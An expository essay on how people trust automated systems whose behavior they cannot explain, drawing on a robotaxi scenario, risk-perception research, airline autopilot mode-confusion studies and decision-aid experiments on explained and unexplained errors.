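# Unexplained AI behavior and the trust of people who bear its risks without control

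## Trust, control and the three positions people can be in

Research on trust in automation asks when people rely on machines that act without step-by-step direction, and whether they are right to. Engineers and psychologists developed it mainly around operators, the people who direct or supervise a system and can intervene, such as pilots, ships' officers and controllers in paper mills. Automated systems now also affect people who do not operate them. A robotaxi, a taxi that drives on public roads without a human driver, carries passengers and passes cyclists. An AI agent, an AI system that can take actions such as sending messages or changing files to carry out tasks, can affect people who have never heard of it. When such a system does something nobody present can explain, what people can learn from the behavior and do about it depends a good deal on their position in relation to the system.

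Suppose a robotaxi is driving down a city street at 25 miles an hour when it brakes hard and stops, though the lane ahead looks clear. A remote supervisor, who watches several cars from an office, gets an alert, opens the camera feed and sees an empty lane. The supervisor can hold the car where it is, send it on, or flag the drive for an engineer, who may find the cause by evening. The rider has a screen that shows only the route and a help button that connects to someone in the same office. If that doesn't help, the rider can get out, and can take the bus tomorrow. A cyclist behind the car brakes and stops just short of the bumper, and then the car drives off. The cyclist now knows that these cars sometimes stop suddenly, but has no idea why, and may well meet another one on the way home.

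The engineer might find that the car braked for a child who had stepped out from behind a parked van, where the roof sensors could detect the child but the cyclist could not see them. Or the engineer might find that the software had mistaken a plastic bag for a child. Only the stop for the bag would be an error, meaning an action that is wrong given what the system is supposed to do. An action is unexpected if it differs from what the observer predicted, and unexplained if the affected person cannot find out its cause at the time, even if an engineer could later. The braking was both unexpected and unexplained for the cyclist in either case.

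A behavior can also have some of these properties without the others. A commuter who has watched the cars stall at the same junction every morning expects the next stall, even though it is an error and the commuter has never learned the reason. Aviation researchers call an operator's experience of an unexpected action an automation surprise, but the action may have a good cause. People will underrate a cautious car if they count every unexplained stop as an error, and overrate a bad one if they assume each stop was for a child they couldn't see.

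### Trust, reliance and calibration

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, two engineers at the University of Iowa. They found that earlier writers had defined trust as an attitude, an intention or a behavior, and they arranged these in a sequence. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behavior if circumstances allow. Lee and See use "trust" for the attitude, meaning a person's sense that a machine or another person will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is acting on that sense, for example by not intervening, by boarding, or by stepping into the road.

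People's behavior around a system often doesn't match their trust in it. An operator may trust an autopilot but not have time to engage it. A cyclist may distrust robotaxis but keep riding among them because they fill the only road to work. A company would therefore learn little about cyclists' opinion of its cars by counting how many still ride there.

A rival definition, which Lee and See described as the most widely used, makes trust a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. In *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) apply that wording to AI and credit it to Lee and See, who had argued for keeping trust separate from any intention to act. The choice of definition matters for people who never chose the system, such as the cyclist, because willingness implies some kind of consent, which they did not give.

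Even the definition of trust as an attitude has to be broadened to cover the cyclist. Lee and See considered machines that work on a person's behalf, and they wrote that trust is not involved when the person does not depend on the machine to achieve a goal of their own. The robotaxi works for the rider. But the cyclist wants to get home unhurt, and that depends partly on how the car brakes, so the broader expectation of not being let down seems to fit.

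Calibration is the match between a person's trust and how well the system performs. Overtrust is trust that exceeds performance. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Undertrust, which they call distrust, is trust that falls short of performance. For example, some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. A rise in trust is therefore an improvement only if the system deserved more trust than it had.

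Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between the parts and functions of a system. This matters a great deal for unexplained behavior. A rider who is relaxed on a wide dry avenue but tense at roadworks has trust with high functional specificity, while one who thinks the cars are either simply fine or simply dangerous has trust with low specificity. High specificity makes trust more likely to be well calibrated, but it requires information about which function did what.

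That information covers performance (what the system does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). When an action is unexplained, people see the performance but not the process. Lee and See, drawing on studies of trust between people, report that trust with a single basis can be volatile, and that trust based on an understanding of motives is less fragile than trust based on reliability alone. The supervisor in the invented scene has some access to all three kinds of information, while the cyclist has only a few glimpses of performance and whatever friends and newspapers pass on. Lee and See call it a challenge to extrapolate from people to machines, but if the findings carry over, one bad encounter should change the cyclist's trust more than the supervisor's.

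### Four questions about a person's position

An operator directs or supervises the system and can intervene. A passenger chose to use it but cannot steer it. A third party, or non-user, neither uses nor directs the system but is exposed to its actions. Four questions distinguish these positions. One is about performance feedback, meaning what a person sees of the system's behavior over repeated encounters.

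| Position | Did they choose the exposure? | Do they get performance feedback? | Can they intervene? | Can they get an explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Usually, by taking the job | Yes, often and across many situations | Yes, if there is time | Often, from training, logs or engineers |
| Passenger | Yes, by boarding | Some, from their own trips | Barely: they can ask for a stop or get out | Sometimes, if the company answers |
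| Third party | No | Patchy, from chance encounters | No, though they can protect themselves | Rarely, and they may not know whom to ask |

The table gives default answers, but real cases don't always fit them. A pilot can be hurt if the aircraft crashes, while a robotaxi's remote supervisor is in no physical danger. A supervisor who hears of a hard stop a second after it happened could not have prevented it, even if preventing it was officially part of the job. The same person can be a passenger one day and a third party the next, and the feedback they got as a passenger will affect how they act in traffic. Third parties also have some power. A cyclist can stay another ten feet back, but that means adapting to someone else's machine without changing how it behaves.

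The answers also affect one another. Someone who has taken fifty rides makes a better-informed choice to board than someone taking their first. The power to intervene is less useful without an explanation, because a supervisor who does not know why a car stopped cannot easily tell whether it is safe to send it on.

All four questions concern control and information, but they do not cover who benefits. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) fills that gap with a method from the ethics of risk. It begins by sorting the people involved into three roles: those exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide about it. Hansson and a colleague had set out the same roles in 2007, along with seven questions about the relationships between the parties, which they applied to railway problems. Because one person can hold two or all three roles, the next step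 in the 2018 method is to look for combinations that are ethically problematic. The method then weighs risks against benefits for individuals and examines how both are distributed.

In the robotaxi scene, the company decides and benefits. The rider benefits and bears risk, but decides only whether to board. The cyclist bears risk and seems neither to decide nor to benefit. The supervisor has the most control over the car in the moment but barely figures in this analysis, because more senior people probably decided to put the cars on that street. Controlling a machine is different from having the authority to decide whether it runs at all, and an explanation may have to come from whoever has that authority.

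Conventional risk analysis would accept the fleet if its total benefits to everyone outweighed its total risks. The ethics of clinical trials uses a stricter standard, under which the benefits to each individual must outweigh the risks to that same individual. A fleet with thousands of satisfied riders could meet the first standard and still fail the second because of the risk to the cyclist. Defenders of the fleet can reasonably reply that the cyclist also benefits if the car brakes more reliably than the human driver it replaces. But this reply depends on a performance record, and the cyclist is less able to check that record than anyone else in the scene. The stricter standard is also problematic because it would seem to rule out a good deal of ordinary traffic along with the robotaxis.

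### Risks people did not choose, cannot control or do not understand

The best-known early evidence on whether people mind risks more when they have no control over them came from accident statistics. In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr treated the risks a society had historically lived with as a sign of the risks it was prepared to accept, an approach economists call revealed preferences. He estimated the risk of death and the benefit for a number of activities, plotted one against the other, and drew separate curves for voluntary and involuntary exposure. From the gap between the curves, he concluded that the public would accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He also concluded that the acceptable risk grew roughly with the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would make about eight times the risk acceptable.

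The direction of this finding has held up better than the number. Otway and Cohen (1975) refitted Starr's data in *Revealed Preferences* and found that risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit for voluntary activities and roughly the sixth power for involuntary ones. For the involuntary curve, they dropped one of the four points, natural hazards, because Starr had assigned it no benefit and its position on the benefit axis was therefore arbitrary. The refitted lines cross, so the ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk depends on the level of benefit at which it is measured. The remaining points were also uncertain. Starr put the benefit of electric power at about $1,000 per person, while a different but reasonable calculation gave about $100. Otway and Cohen still thought that personal control and the chance to avoid exposure were important to which risks people accept, but they called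 any numerical ratio drawn from these data speculative, which is a good reason not to rely on the factor of 1,000.

They also raised a problem that refitting the data cannot solve. Accident records show the risks people ran but not how they perceived those risks at the time. In 1978 the psychologist Paul Slovic, with Baruch Fischhoff and other colleagues, asked people directly. They had 76 people from the League of Women Voters in Oregon judge 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Participants estimated risks or benefits, said whether the present level of risk was acceptable, and rated each item on nine seven-point scales. The scales included how voluntary the risk is, how far a person's own skill can avert harm, how new the risk is, and how well scientists and the people exposed understand it. Participants generally thought current risks were too high, which counts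 against Starr's premise that a society accepts the risks it lives with.

The nine scales largely reduced to two underlying dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, which Slovic's 1987 review in *Science* put into their well-known form. According to the summary of this work in *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016), dread is associated with lack of control, catastrophic or fatal effects, and an unequal distribution of risks and benefits. Unfamiliarity, or unknown risk, is associated with hazards that are new, delayed, hard to observe, and poorly understood by science or by those exposed.

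Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the 1978 study with 83 US residents recruited online in 2013. The ranking of the risks was practically unchanged after 35 years, but dread had more influence. Involuntariness, which had grouped with the unknown in 1978, now contributed strongly to dread, as did lack of control. On a scale where each participant's least risky item scored 10, nuclear power averaged 64 and motor vehicles 50, although cars kill and injure far more people.

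Robotaxis were not on the list. We can only guess that a cyclist would rate them as new, unchosen and outside the cyclist's control, and that an unexplained stop would make them seem poorly understood as well. The samples were small and unrepresentative, and rating words on a list doesn't directly measure how people behave in traffic. The two dimensions describe which ratings go together but don't establish that lack of control causes dread.

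The survey also did not distinguish the three positions when it asked about motor vehicles, which were a single item. Participants were told to count drivers, passengers, bicyclists and pedestrians together when judging risk, and to pick a middle voluntariness rating when people choose some of the risks and not others. Their ratings therefore averaged out any difference between drivers and pedestrians. Starr's analysis similarly treated motor vehicles as a single point on the involuntary curve, even though drivers choose to drive. Both lines of work support the view that choice, control and understanding matter to people, but neither measured how differently an operator, a passenger and a third party judge the same machine.

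### How far one failure should lower trust

The numbers in this example are an illustration and describe no real vehicle. An observer divides a robotaxi's driving into ten equally common kinds of situation, such as junctions, roadworks and heavy rain, and expects the car to fail in 1% of encounters of each kind. How firmly the observer holds that expectation matters as well, and a Beta distribution, a standard way of writing down a belief about an unknown rate, records both things. Its two numbers work like a tally of failures and successes. Beta(1, 99) is the belief of someone who has, in effect, counted 1 failure and 99 successes, and the expected failure rate is the failures divided by the total:

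1 / (1 + 99) = 1%

Now the car fails once, at roadworks. The observer adds one failure to the tally for roadworks, which becomes Beta(2, 99), and the expected rate there rises to

2 / (2 + 99) = 2 / 101 ≈ 1.98%

Suppose the observer knows that the cause is confined to roadworks; perhaps the software misreads one type of temporary sign. The other nine estimates stay at 1%, and the average over all ten kinds of situation is

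(9 × 1% + 1.98%) / 10 ≈ 1.1%

Suppose instead that the observer does not know the cause and treats the failure as bearing equally on all ten kinds, as if they shared a single fault or general level of competence. The observer then adds the failure to every tally, so every estimate rises to 1.98%, and so does the average. The average has risen ten times as much, even though the observer has seen the same event.

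Not knowing the cause justifies raising the average above about 1.1% only if the cause might be shared across situations. An observer who is sure that the fault is confined to one kind of situation, but unsure which one, would spread the extra risk over all ten estimates, and the average would still be about 1.1%. If the observer gives even odds to a shared cause and a confined one, the average is about 1.54%, halfway between the averages for the two cases. A single failure does not shift those odds, because it had the same 1% chance under both hypotheses.

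So the wide update is reasonable to the extent that a shared cause is likely. With robotaxis it often will be, because the same software and sensors may handle junctions, rain and roadworks, and a fault in one car may be present in every car of the fleet. Slovic made a related point in 1987. A train wreck in a familiar, well-understood system may cause little public alarm beyond the people it affects, while a small accident in a system that people regard as poorly understood can cause a great deal, because they take it as a sign of worse to come. That reaction can be a sound inference when nobody can explain the failure, even if it looks excessive given the number of people hurt.

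It becomes an overreaction when the observer has reason to think the cause is narrow and ignores it. That reason could be a credible account of the misread sign, or a long clean record in the other nine situations, where a shared fault would probably have shown up. The longer the record, the less any single event should change an estimate. Someone who expects a 1% failure rate based on 100 failures in 10,000 trials should raise that estimate only to 101/10,001, or about 1.01%, after one more failure. This calculation assumes that the event was a failure. If the car braked for a child whom the observer could not see, the stop should count as a success.

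Getting back to the old estimate takes 99 uneventful encounters, which bring the tally to 2 failures in 200. A supervisor who watches fifty encounters a day sees that many in two days, but a cyclist who made the wide update and passes one robotaxi a week needs nearly two years.

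## Airline pilots surprised by their autopilots

Airline pilots have most of what the cyclist behind the robotaxi lacked, including training and an off switch, but their automation still surprises them.

For much of a flight, the crew of a modern airliner steers by giving instructions to automated systems. An autopilot moves the control surfaces, an autothrottle sets the engine power, and a flight management system, the computer that holds the planned route, gives both their targets. The flight mode is the setting that determines which quantities these systems are set to hold and which controls they use to hold them. In vertical-speed mode, for example, the autopilot raises or lowers the nose to hold a chosen rate of descent, while the autothrottle adjusts engine power to hold the airspeed. In some other descent modes, the engines idle and the autopilot holds the airspeed by adjusting the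 angle of the nose, so the rate of descent depends on the angle needed. The airspeed can look right in both cases while the aircraft descends gently in one and very steeply in the other.

*Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots*, a 2021 survey, describes several ways that modes can change. A pilot can press a button to engage a mode at once, or arm a mode that engages later, when the aircraft meets some condition, such as crossing the radio beam that leads down to the runway. The automation can also change mode with no instruction, for instance to stop the aircraft from flying too fast. Finally, a mode can change as a side effect when the pilot enters something else, such as a new altitude.

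### How an indirect mode change leads to a surprise

In 1990 an Indian Airlines Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, traced how an indirect mode change contributed to the accident. The aircraft had come within 200 feet of an altitude the pilot had selected earlier, which put the autopilot into a phase called altitude acquisition. The pilot then selected a lower altitude. During altitude acquisition, this both stores the new target and switches the automation to a mode called open descent. Ordinarily it only stores the target, and the pilot has to pull a knob to start descending towards it.

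In open descent the engines went to idle, and the autopilot kept the selected speed by pointing the nose down. The altitude limits the crew had programmed no longer applied. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot, not knowing the aircraft was so close to the earlier target, had no reason to expect a mode change and may not have watched the mode display closely. Ten seconds before impact, the crew discovered what had happened, but with the engines at idle it was too late to recover.

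The mode confusion in this account began when open descent engaged, but the automation surprise came only when the crew noticed. In between, the automation worked as designed for that mode.

A similar confusion could arise on one airliner of the period, where pilots used the same display to enter a descent as either a vertical speed or a flight path angle. Sarter and Woods pointed out that 2,500 feet a minute and 2.5 degrees looked almost identical on it. At a ground speed of 140 knots, however, a slope of 2.5 degrees loses only about 620 feet a minute, a quarter of the other figure. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett tested this kind of mix-up on 12 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots flew landing approaches by commanding a flight path angle, and on one approach an experimenter triggered vertical-speed mode instead. Ten of the 12 did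 not detect the high rate of descent until the aircraft was well off its intended path.

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, concluded that surprises are most likely when three conditions converge:

- The system acts without an immediately preceding instruction from the crew.
- The pilot's mental model, meaning the pilot's understanding of how the automation works in different situations, has gaps.
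- The feedback about what the automation is doing, and what it will do next, is weak.

Bangalore fits all three, with the qualification that the pilot did give an instruction, though not one to change mode. The feedback was weak in that the information was displayed but easy to miss. Airliners show the current mode as a code of a few letters at the top of the main flight display. Crews usually spend less than 5% of their viewing time on this code, according to an eye-tracking study by Mumaw and colleagues that the Brazilian paper cites. Woods and Sarter found that crews mostly discover a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behavior, for example when it flies past the point where it should have started descending, which leaves them less time to correct the problem.

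A crew can check the target altitude and still miss a change of mode. *CALLBACK*, a NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System bulletin based on reports from flight crews, describes an incident in which both pilots of a small Embraer jet confirmed that they had entered 3,000 feet as their next altitude, then missed a change in the vertical mode on the way down.

Woods and Sarter drew the three conditions from surveys, incident reports and simulator sessions. None of these varied one condition while holding the others constant, so they don't show how much each contributes. But the conditions explain why a well-trained crew with working equipment can be surprised.

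### What pilots did not know about their own automation

Sarter and Woods had begun by surveying pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline. They sent the survey to 887 pilots and got 135 replies. About two-thirds of those who replied agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that they still did not understand some of its modes and features. Pilots whom the automation had surprised or confused may have been more likely to reply, so these shares could be too high for the airline as a whole.

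Pilots sent in 38 reports about the logic of vertical navigation, the mode that flies a programmed climb or descent, and 28 about mode changes they had not commanded. One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. The crew did not change the cruise altitude in the computer, and the aircraft stayed level when it reached the point where it should have begun its descent. By the time they worked out why, the airspeed had fallen from 280 knots to 190. When they started down, the computer commanded a descent of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

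Another set of reports concerned the flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show the pilot where to point the nose. Pilots described commands that seemed wrong or needlessly abrupt, and some said they had lost confidence in the bars as a result. They distrusted this one function without rejecting the whole system, which fits Lee and See's concept of functional specificity.

Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300, during fifteen training sessions, to see whether inexperience caused such problems. The crews soon mastered routine operations. Towards the end of the course, their remaining mistakes and questions were about how the parts of the system worked together. Some could describe how the autothrottle behaves in a normal takeoff but had trouble applying this to an aborted one.

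Sarter and Woods then ran a simulator study in which 20 pilots flew for an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in service and six were finishing their training on it. Most had no trouble with standard tasks such as changing the route. Before takeoff, they were asked how they would abort the takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the thrust levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 left this step out. Of the four who included it, one thought it was standard procedure and did not know what it was for.

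Other parts of the flight went similarly. Only three pilots could recall all three ways to leave the automatic approach mode, and seven knew none. A crew might need to leave that mode quickly to avoid another aircraft. When Sarter and Woods cut the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway, the symbols for that signal disappeared from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the screen.

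The pilots had more trouble than the earlier surveys suggested, and some were surprised by their own ignorance. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards. Sarter and Woods saw signs that pilots are poorly calibrated about how much they know. They attributed this to pilots relying on a few familiar modes and seldom meeting situations that would expose the gaps in their knowledge. Even many routine flights may teach a pilot very little about rare events such as an aborted takeoff at 40 knots.

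In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (2000), Sarter and Woods reported that mode errors and surprises still occurred during a full simulated mission in a newer aircraft, the Airbus A320, then among the most automated airliners. There also seemed to be more opportunities for pilots to intervene late or not at all. Sarter and Woods suggested that the greater autonomy of the aircraft's systems, and the closer links between them, might be responsible.

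### Whether a surprise lowers trust

These studies showed that surprises happen and why, but barely covered how they affect trust. A survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots provides evidence on that. De Boer and Hurts (2017) used it in *Automation surprise* to estimate that a pilot is surprised about three times a year on average. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes, and during duty periods of more than eight hours. Fewer than 10% of surprises put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as a wrong altitude.

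De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used the same survey to compare two accounts of how pilots think. In Parasuraman and Manzey's account, operators overtrust automation while it works, growing complacent and checking it less, and a single contradiction can then cut their trust considerably. In Rankin, Woltjer and Field's account, a pilot interprets events through a current understanding of the situation and is surprised when observations stop fitting it. The pilot then revises that understanding, and trust need not fall. De Boer and Dekker drew three contrasting predictions from these accounts and tested them against the pilots' answers about their most recent surprise.

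| | If overtrust is the problem | If pilots are revising an understanding | What pilots reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust afterwards | Falls considerably | Need not fall | 59% no change, 9% a large fall |
| How the surprise comes to light | Through an alert or a colleague | Through the pilot's own observation | 89% noticed it themselves |
| Main cause | Too much trust, poor awareness of the situation | Too little knowledge of the automation | A malfunction in 63% of events |

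Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 106 said their trust had not changed. Another 17 chose one of the top three points on a six-point scale, which de Boer and Dekker counted as a strong reduction. The remaining 57, about 32%, reported a smaller reduction. De Boer and Dekker concluded that the answers fit the second account and count against the first.

The figures on trust support this less firmly than the table suggests. De Boer and Dekker report Parasuraman and Manzey's claim as being that one contradiction *may* reduce trust considerably, which could be true even if most contradictions do not. De Boer and Dekker's statistical test shows only that the answers were not spread evenly over the scale. It would have shown the same if nearly every pilot had reported a collapse of trust.

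Pilots were also describing the last surprise they could recall, and by then they may have found the cause, talked it over with colleagues and flown many uneventful flights. A pilot whose trust dropped sharply for a week and then recovered could truthfully have answered "no change".

The scale ran from "trust in automation did not change" to "much less trust in automation", so pilots could not report trusting the system more after working out what it had done. Pilots who did would presumably have ticked "no change", and the 106 may include some of them. The question also began with a statement that surprises can make automation seem less trustworthy. If that wording had any effect, it probably pushed answers towards less trust, which makes it more impressive that most pilots reported no loss of trust.

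The finding that 89% of pilots noticed the surprise themselves is weaker evidence, because the survey asked about the last time the pilot had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", which selects events that the pilot noticed. *Understanding Automation Surprise* (Trippe and Mauro, 2015) analyzed 234 surprises that US airline crews had reported to NASA's system in 2012. Air traffic control detected the problem before the crew or at the same moment in 20% of them, and before the crew in 63% of the cases where the aircraft had strayed off course. None of the Dutch pilots said that air traffic control had noticed the problem first. Part of the difference must come from the kind of event, since crews are more likely to file a report when a controller has caught them off course.

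### What it means that pilots blamed a malfunction

The percentages for causes are easy to misread because they have different bases. Pilots could name several causes for each event, and they named 315 for 180 events. The 63% for malfunction is a share of events. De Boer and Dekker give 12% for too much trust or complacency, which pilots named 38 times, but that is a share of all causes named; as a share of events it is 21%. Lack of situational awareness, named 25 times, is likewise 8% of causes but 14% of events.

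De Boer and Dekker also give 24% for wrong manual input and 19% for lack of knowledge of the aircraft's systems, but do not say what these are percentages of. If they are shares of events, as seems likely, then pilots blamed too much trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge. The case for the second account would then depend heavily on how one reads "malfunction". Pilots' answers to a separate question about surprises in general give that account some support. They rated lack of knowledge a slightly more frequent cause than too much trust, at 3.1 against 2.9 on a six-point scale.

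De Boer and Dekker interpret "malfunction" as a sign that pilots had not understood the system. They argue that airliner automation has to pass demanding certification, so a real breakdown or design error is less likely than a pilot misunderstanding what the system should be doing. This interpretation is plausible, but it takes the most common answer in the survey to mean nearly the opposite of what the pilots said.

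Trippe and Mauro's reports allow a partial check of the Dutch figure. They could identify what triggered the surprise in 213 cases. In 24% of these, the trigger was apparently the automation or another technical system. In 66%, it was something the pilots had done, usually while trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control or cope with an equipment problem. If the Dutch events were at all similar, malfunctions caused far fewer than 63% of them, and many of the pilots who blamed a malfunction were probably wrong.

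The Brazilian survey, modeled on the Dutch one, supports the same conclusion. Its 145 pilots reported an average of about two mode confusions a year. Asked for causes, they mentioned high workload and poor awareness of modes 41 times each, and system malfunction 27 times. But mode confusion is by definition a mistake about the automation, so pilots who answered a question about it had already partly accepted that the automation was working.

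A more direct test of understanding comes from Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*. They described surprising events to 202 airline pilots, each of whom got three out of a set of five, and asked what could have caused them. In every event the automation was working properly. Among the 178 pilots whose answers were usable, the share who gave only acceptable explanations depended heavily on the event:

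| Event | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable |
|---|---|
| The aircraft overshoots the radio beam to the runway after a sharp turn | 83% |
| It keeps climbing after the pilot enters a new altitude during altitude capture | 49% |
| It flies straight on after takeoff although the pilot has commanded a turn | 48% |
| It fails to join the approach to a newly assigned runway | 29% |
| It misses altitude limits in a programmed descent | 21% |

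The overshoot was easy because a pilot flying by hand would face the same problem. The two hardest events depended on calculations inside the flight management computer that the crew cannot see. Altitude capture resembles what happened at Bangalore. In both cases, a new altitude had an unexpected effect because of the phase the autopilot was in. Flight experience did not measurably affect performance. Yet fewer than 5% of the pilots said they knew little or very little about automation.

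So many of the Dutch pilots probably kept their trust in a system whose behavior they had misdiagnosed. That trust could have been well calibrated. The median pilot in the survey made 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year comes to roughly one in every 112 flights. With a record that long, one more surprise should barely change what a pilot expects. And if the automation had followed its design, a pilot might reasonably keep trusting it and decide to learn more about the mode that caused the surprise.

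But a pilot whose trust stayed steady may have trusted the system too much all along. De Boer and Dekker asked how much trust had changed, but not how high it had been, so their survey cannot show whether steady trust was excessive. They also did not ask about each mode separately, and a pilot could have become warier of vertical navigation while trusting everything else as before. A pilot who wrongly blames a failed component does not learn how the system behaves, and may expect maintenance to fix the problem even though the same inputs will produce the same behavior on the next flight.

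Whether crews kept relying on the automation is some further evidence of their trust in it. In the 200 of Trippe and Mauro's cases where they could compare the level of automation before and after the event, 45% of the crews took manual control, and the rest kept using automation in some form. Taking over is sensible when an aircraft is off its path, and does not necessarily mean that the pilot trusts the autopilot any less an hour later. But these cases do show that a pilot who cannot explain what the automation is doing can often stop it first and look for the reason afterwards.

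### Drivers of partly automated cars

Drivers can also operate automation, though with far less training than pilots. A car with Level 2 automation, the industry's term for partial automation, can steer and control its own speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and step in when needed. A driver could experience mode confusion much as a pilot does, believing the car is still steering itself when only the speed control remains on.

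Recent work has looked at a related problem, in which the driver may know which mode the automation is in. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (2026) describes an experiment with a simulated Level 2 car. In every trial with automation, the system failed silently, as if it had not detected a motorcycle whose path crossed the car's. A second motorcycle posed no danger, so drivers could not treat every motorcycle as a threat. The experiment examined how drivers exercise control when they get no warning that the automation has failed. Of Woods and Sarter's three conditions, weak feedback is the most obvious here.

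Drivers may not respond as the Dutch pilots did. The drivers had been warned that the system was in development, might falsely detect objects and could cause a collision. They then experienced a failure in every automated trial, while the pilots experienced a surprise about once in 112 flights. A driver whose trust stayed high through several such trials would be trusting the system too much, but a pilot whose trust stayed just as steady may have been right to trust the autopilot.

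Another difference is that drivers filled in a survey after each trial, which could catch a brief loss of trust that a pilot might have forgotten by the time of the Dutch questionnaire. Outside a simulator, drivers have no second pilot or instructor to discuss a surprise with, so they have less chance of using it to understand the car better.

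## Experiments in which a decision aid's errors are explained or left unexplained

Most of the Dutch pilots reported that a surprise had not changed their trust in the automation, but the survey could not show whether that trust had been at the right level. Laboratory experiments can come closer to showing this because the experimenter decides how often the machine errs. Many use a decision aid, which suggests an answer but leaves the decision to a person. If the aid makes half as many mistakes as the person does, but they still trust it less than their own judgment, they undertrust it.

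### Looking for a soldier in photographs

The main experiments on explaining an aid's errors come from a group led by Mary Dzindolet, a psychologist at Cameron University in Oklahoma. Students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an army post, and judged whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes the group's early studies. Each of about 200 slides appeared for three-quarters of a second, and about half contained a soldier. The experimenters told students that a computer routine scanned each photograph for contrasts that suggested a human being. The aid then displayed "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one.

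Before using this aid, students predicted that it would make only about 14 errors in 200 slides on average, even though the instructions warned that it was not perfect. Students who expected to get a previous participant's answers instead of the aid's predicted about 46 errors.

In other early studies, students gave their own answer before seeing the aid's. Afterwards, they chose whether to be paid for their own decisions or the aid's on ten randomly chosen slides, with each correct decision earning 50 cents in cafeteria coupons. Among students who had already learned that the aid had done far better than they had, 81% still chose their own decisions.

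Distrust explains only part of the reluctance to rely on a decision aid. When students in one experiment gave their reasons, 23% wrote that they trusted the aid less than themselves. Others thought it was fairer for a reward to depend on their own work, which a student could believe even while trusting the aid.

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, reported three studies that used the same kind of task to test how errors and explanations affect trust. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explaining AI, summarizes the design. The aid made either half or twice as many errors as participants had made in the first study. Students rated their trust in the aid, their reliance on it, and their confidence in it and in themselves, after the instructions and again after 200 slides. Some saw the aid's answer only after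 deciding for themselves. In the third study, students also saw the aid's cumulative performance after the first 100 slides.

In experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, students at first considered a decision aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid and relied more on themselves, unless the researchers had told them why it might err. Knowing the reason increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, "even when the trust was unwarranted".

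High expectations may partly explain why unexplained errors damaged trust so much. If a student makes 40 errors in 200 slides and the aid makes 20, the aid will still disappoint anyone who expected it to make only 14. An explanation may soften the disappointment by suggesting that the errors are limited to one kind of slide, just as an observer who learns that a cause is limited to roadworks should not change their estimate for other streets.

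### Raising trust without calibrating it

Knowing why an aid might err doesn't help much in judging how often it does. For example, a good aid could mistake a shadow for a crouching man a few times, and a bad aid could do so many times. Students who heard about such shadows would have a reason to excuse the errors of both aids.

The following invented numbers show how explaining an aid's errors can affect the calibration of trust. A student working alone gets 80% of slides right, a good aid 90%, and a bad aid 60%. The student's trust is the accuracy they expect from the aid after seeing some of its errors. Explaining those errors raises that expectation by 10 percentage points for either aid.

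| | Good aid | Bad aid |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Expected accuracy, errors unexplained | 78% | 72% |
| Expected accuracy, errors explained | 88% | 82% |
| Size of the mismatch, errors unexplained | 12 points | 12 points |
| Size of the mismatch, errors explained | 2 points | 22 points |

The explanation raises trust in both aids, but the average mismatch is 12 points with or without it. Without the explanation, the student expects each aid to do worse than the 80% they can manage alone, so they ignore both, which is a mistake only with the good aid. With the explanation, they expect each aid to do better than 80%, so they follow both, which is a mistake only with the bad aid.

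An employer who is sure the aid is good could still reasonably use such an explanation to reduce undertrust. But the student cannot use it to tell which aid they have. For that, they need information that would differ if the aid were worse, such as its error rate, or information that helps them recognize the slides on which it fails. An explanation can also be wrong, as in some experiments with passengers in simulated driverless cars.

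*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* describes an experiment with a decision aid that was right 87% of the time. Participants who got an explanation rated their trust at 5.49 out of 7, against 5.03 for those who did not, a modest difference of about 0.37 standard deviations. The explanation did not detectably change what participants did. They agreed with the aid on 88% of trials with an explanation and 86% without. When the aid was wrong, they followed it 71% of the time, and the explanation again made no detectable difference.

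Giving people performance figures does not always help either. In one of the early soldier experiments, students knew whether their aid was accurate 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, and they saw its answer before giving their own. Dzindolet and colleagues did not find that students relied more on the better aids. Students were wrong on 27% of the slides where the aid erred and on 13% of those where it was right, so following bad advice was a bigger problem than rejecting good advice. When students had to commit to an answer first, the main problem was that they made too little use of a good aid.

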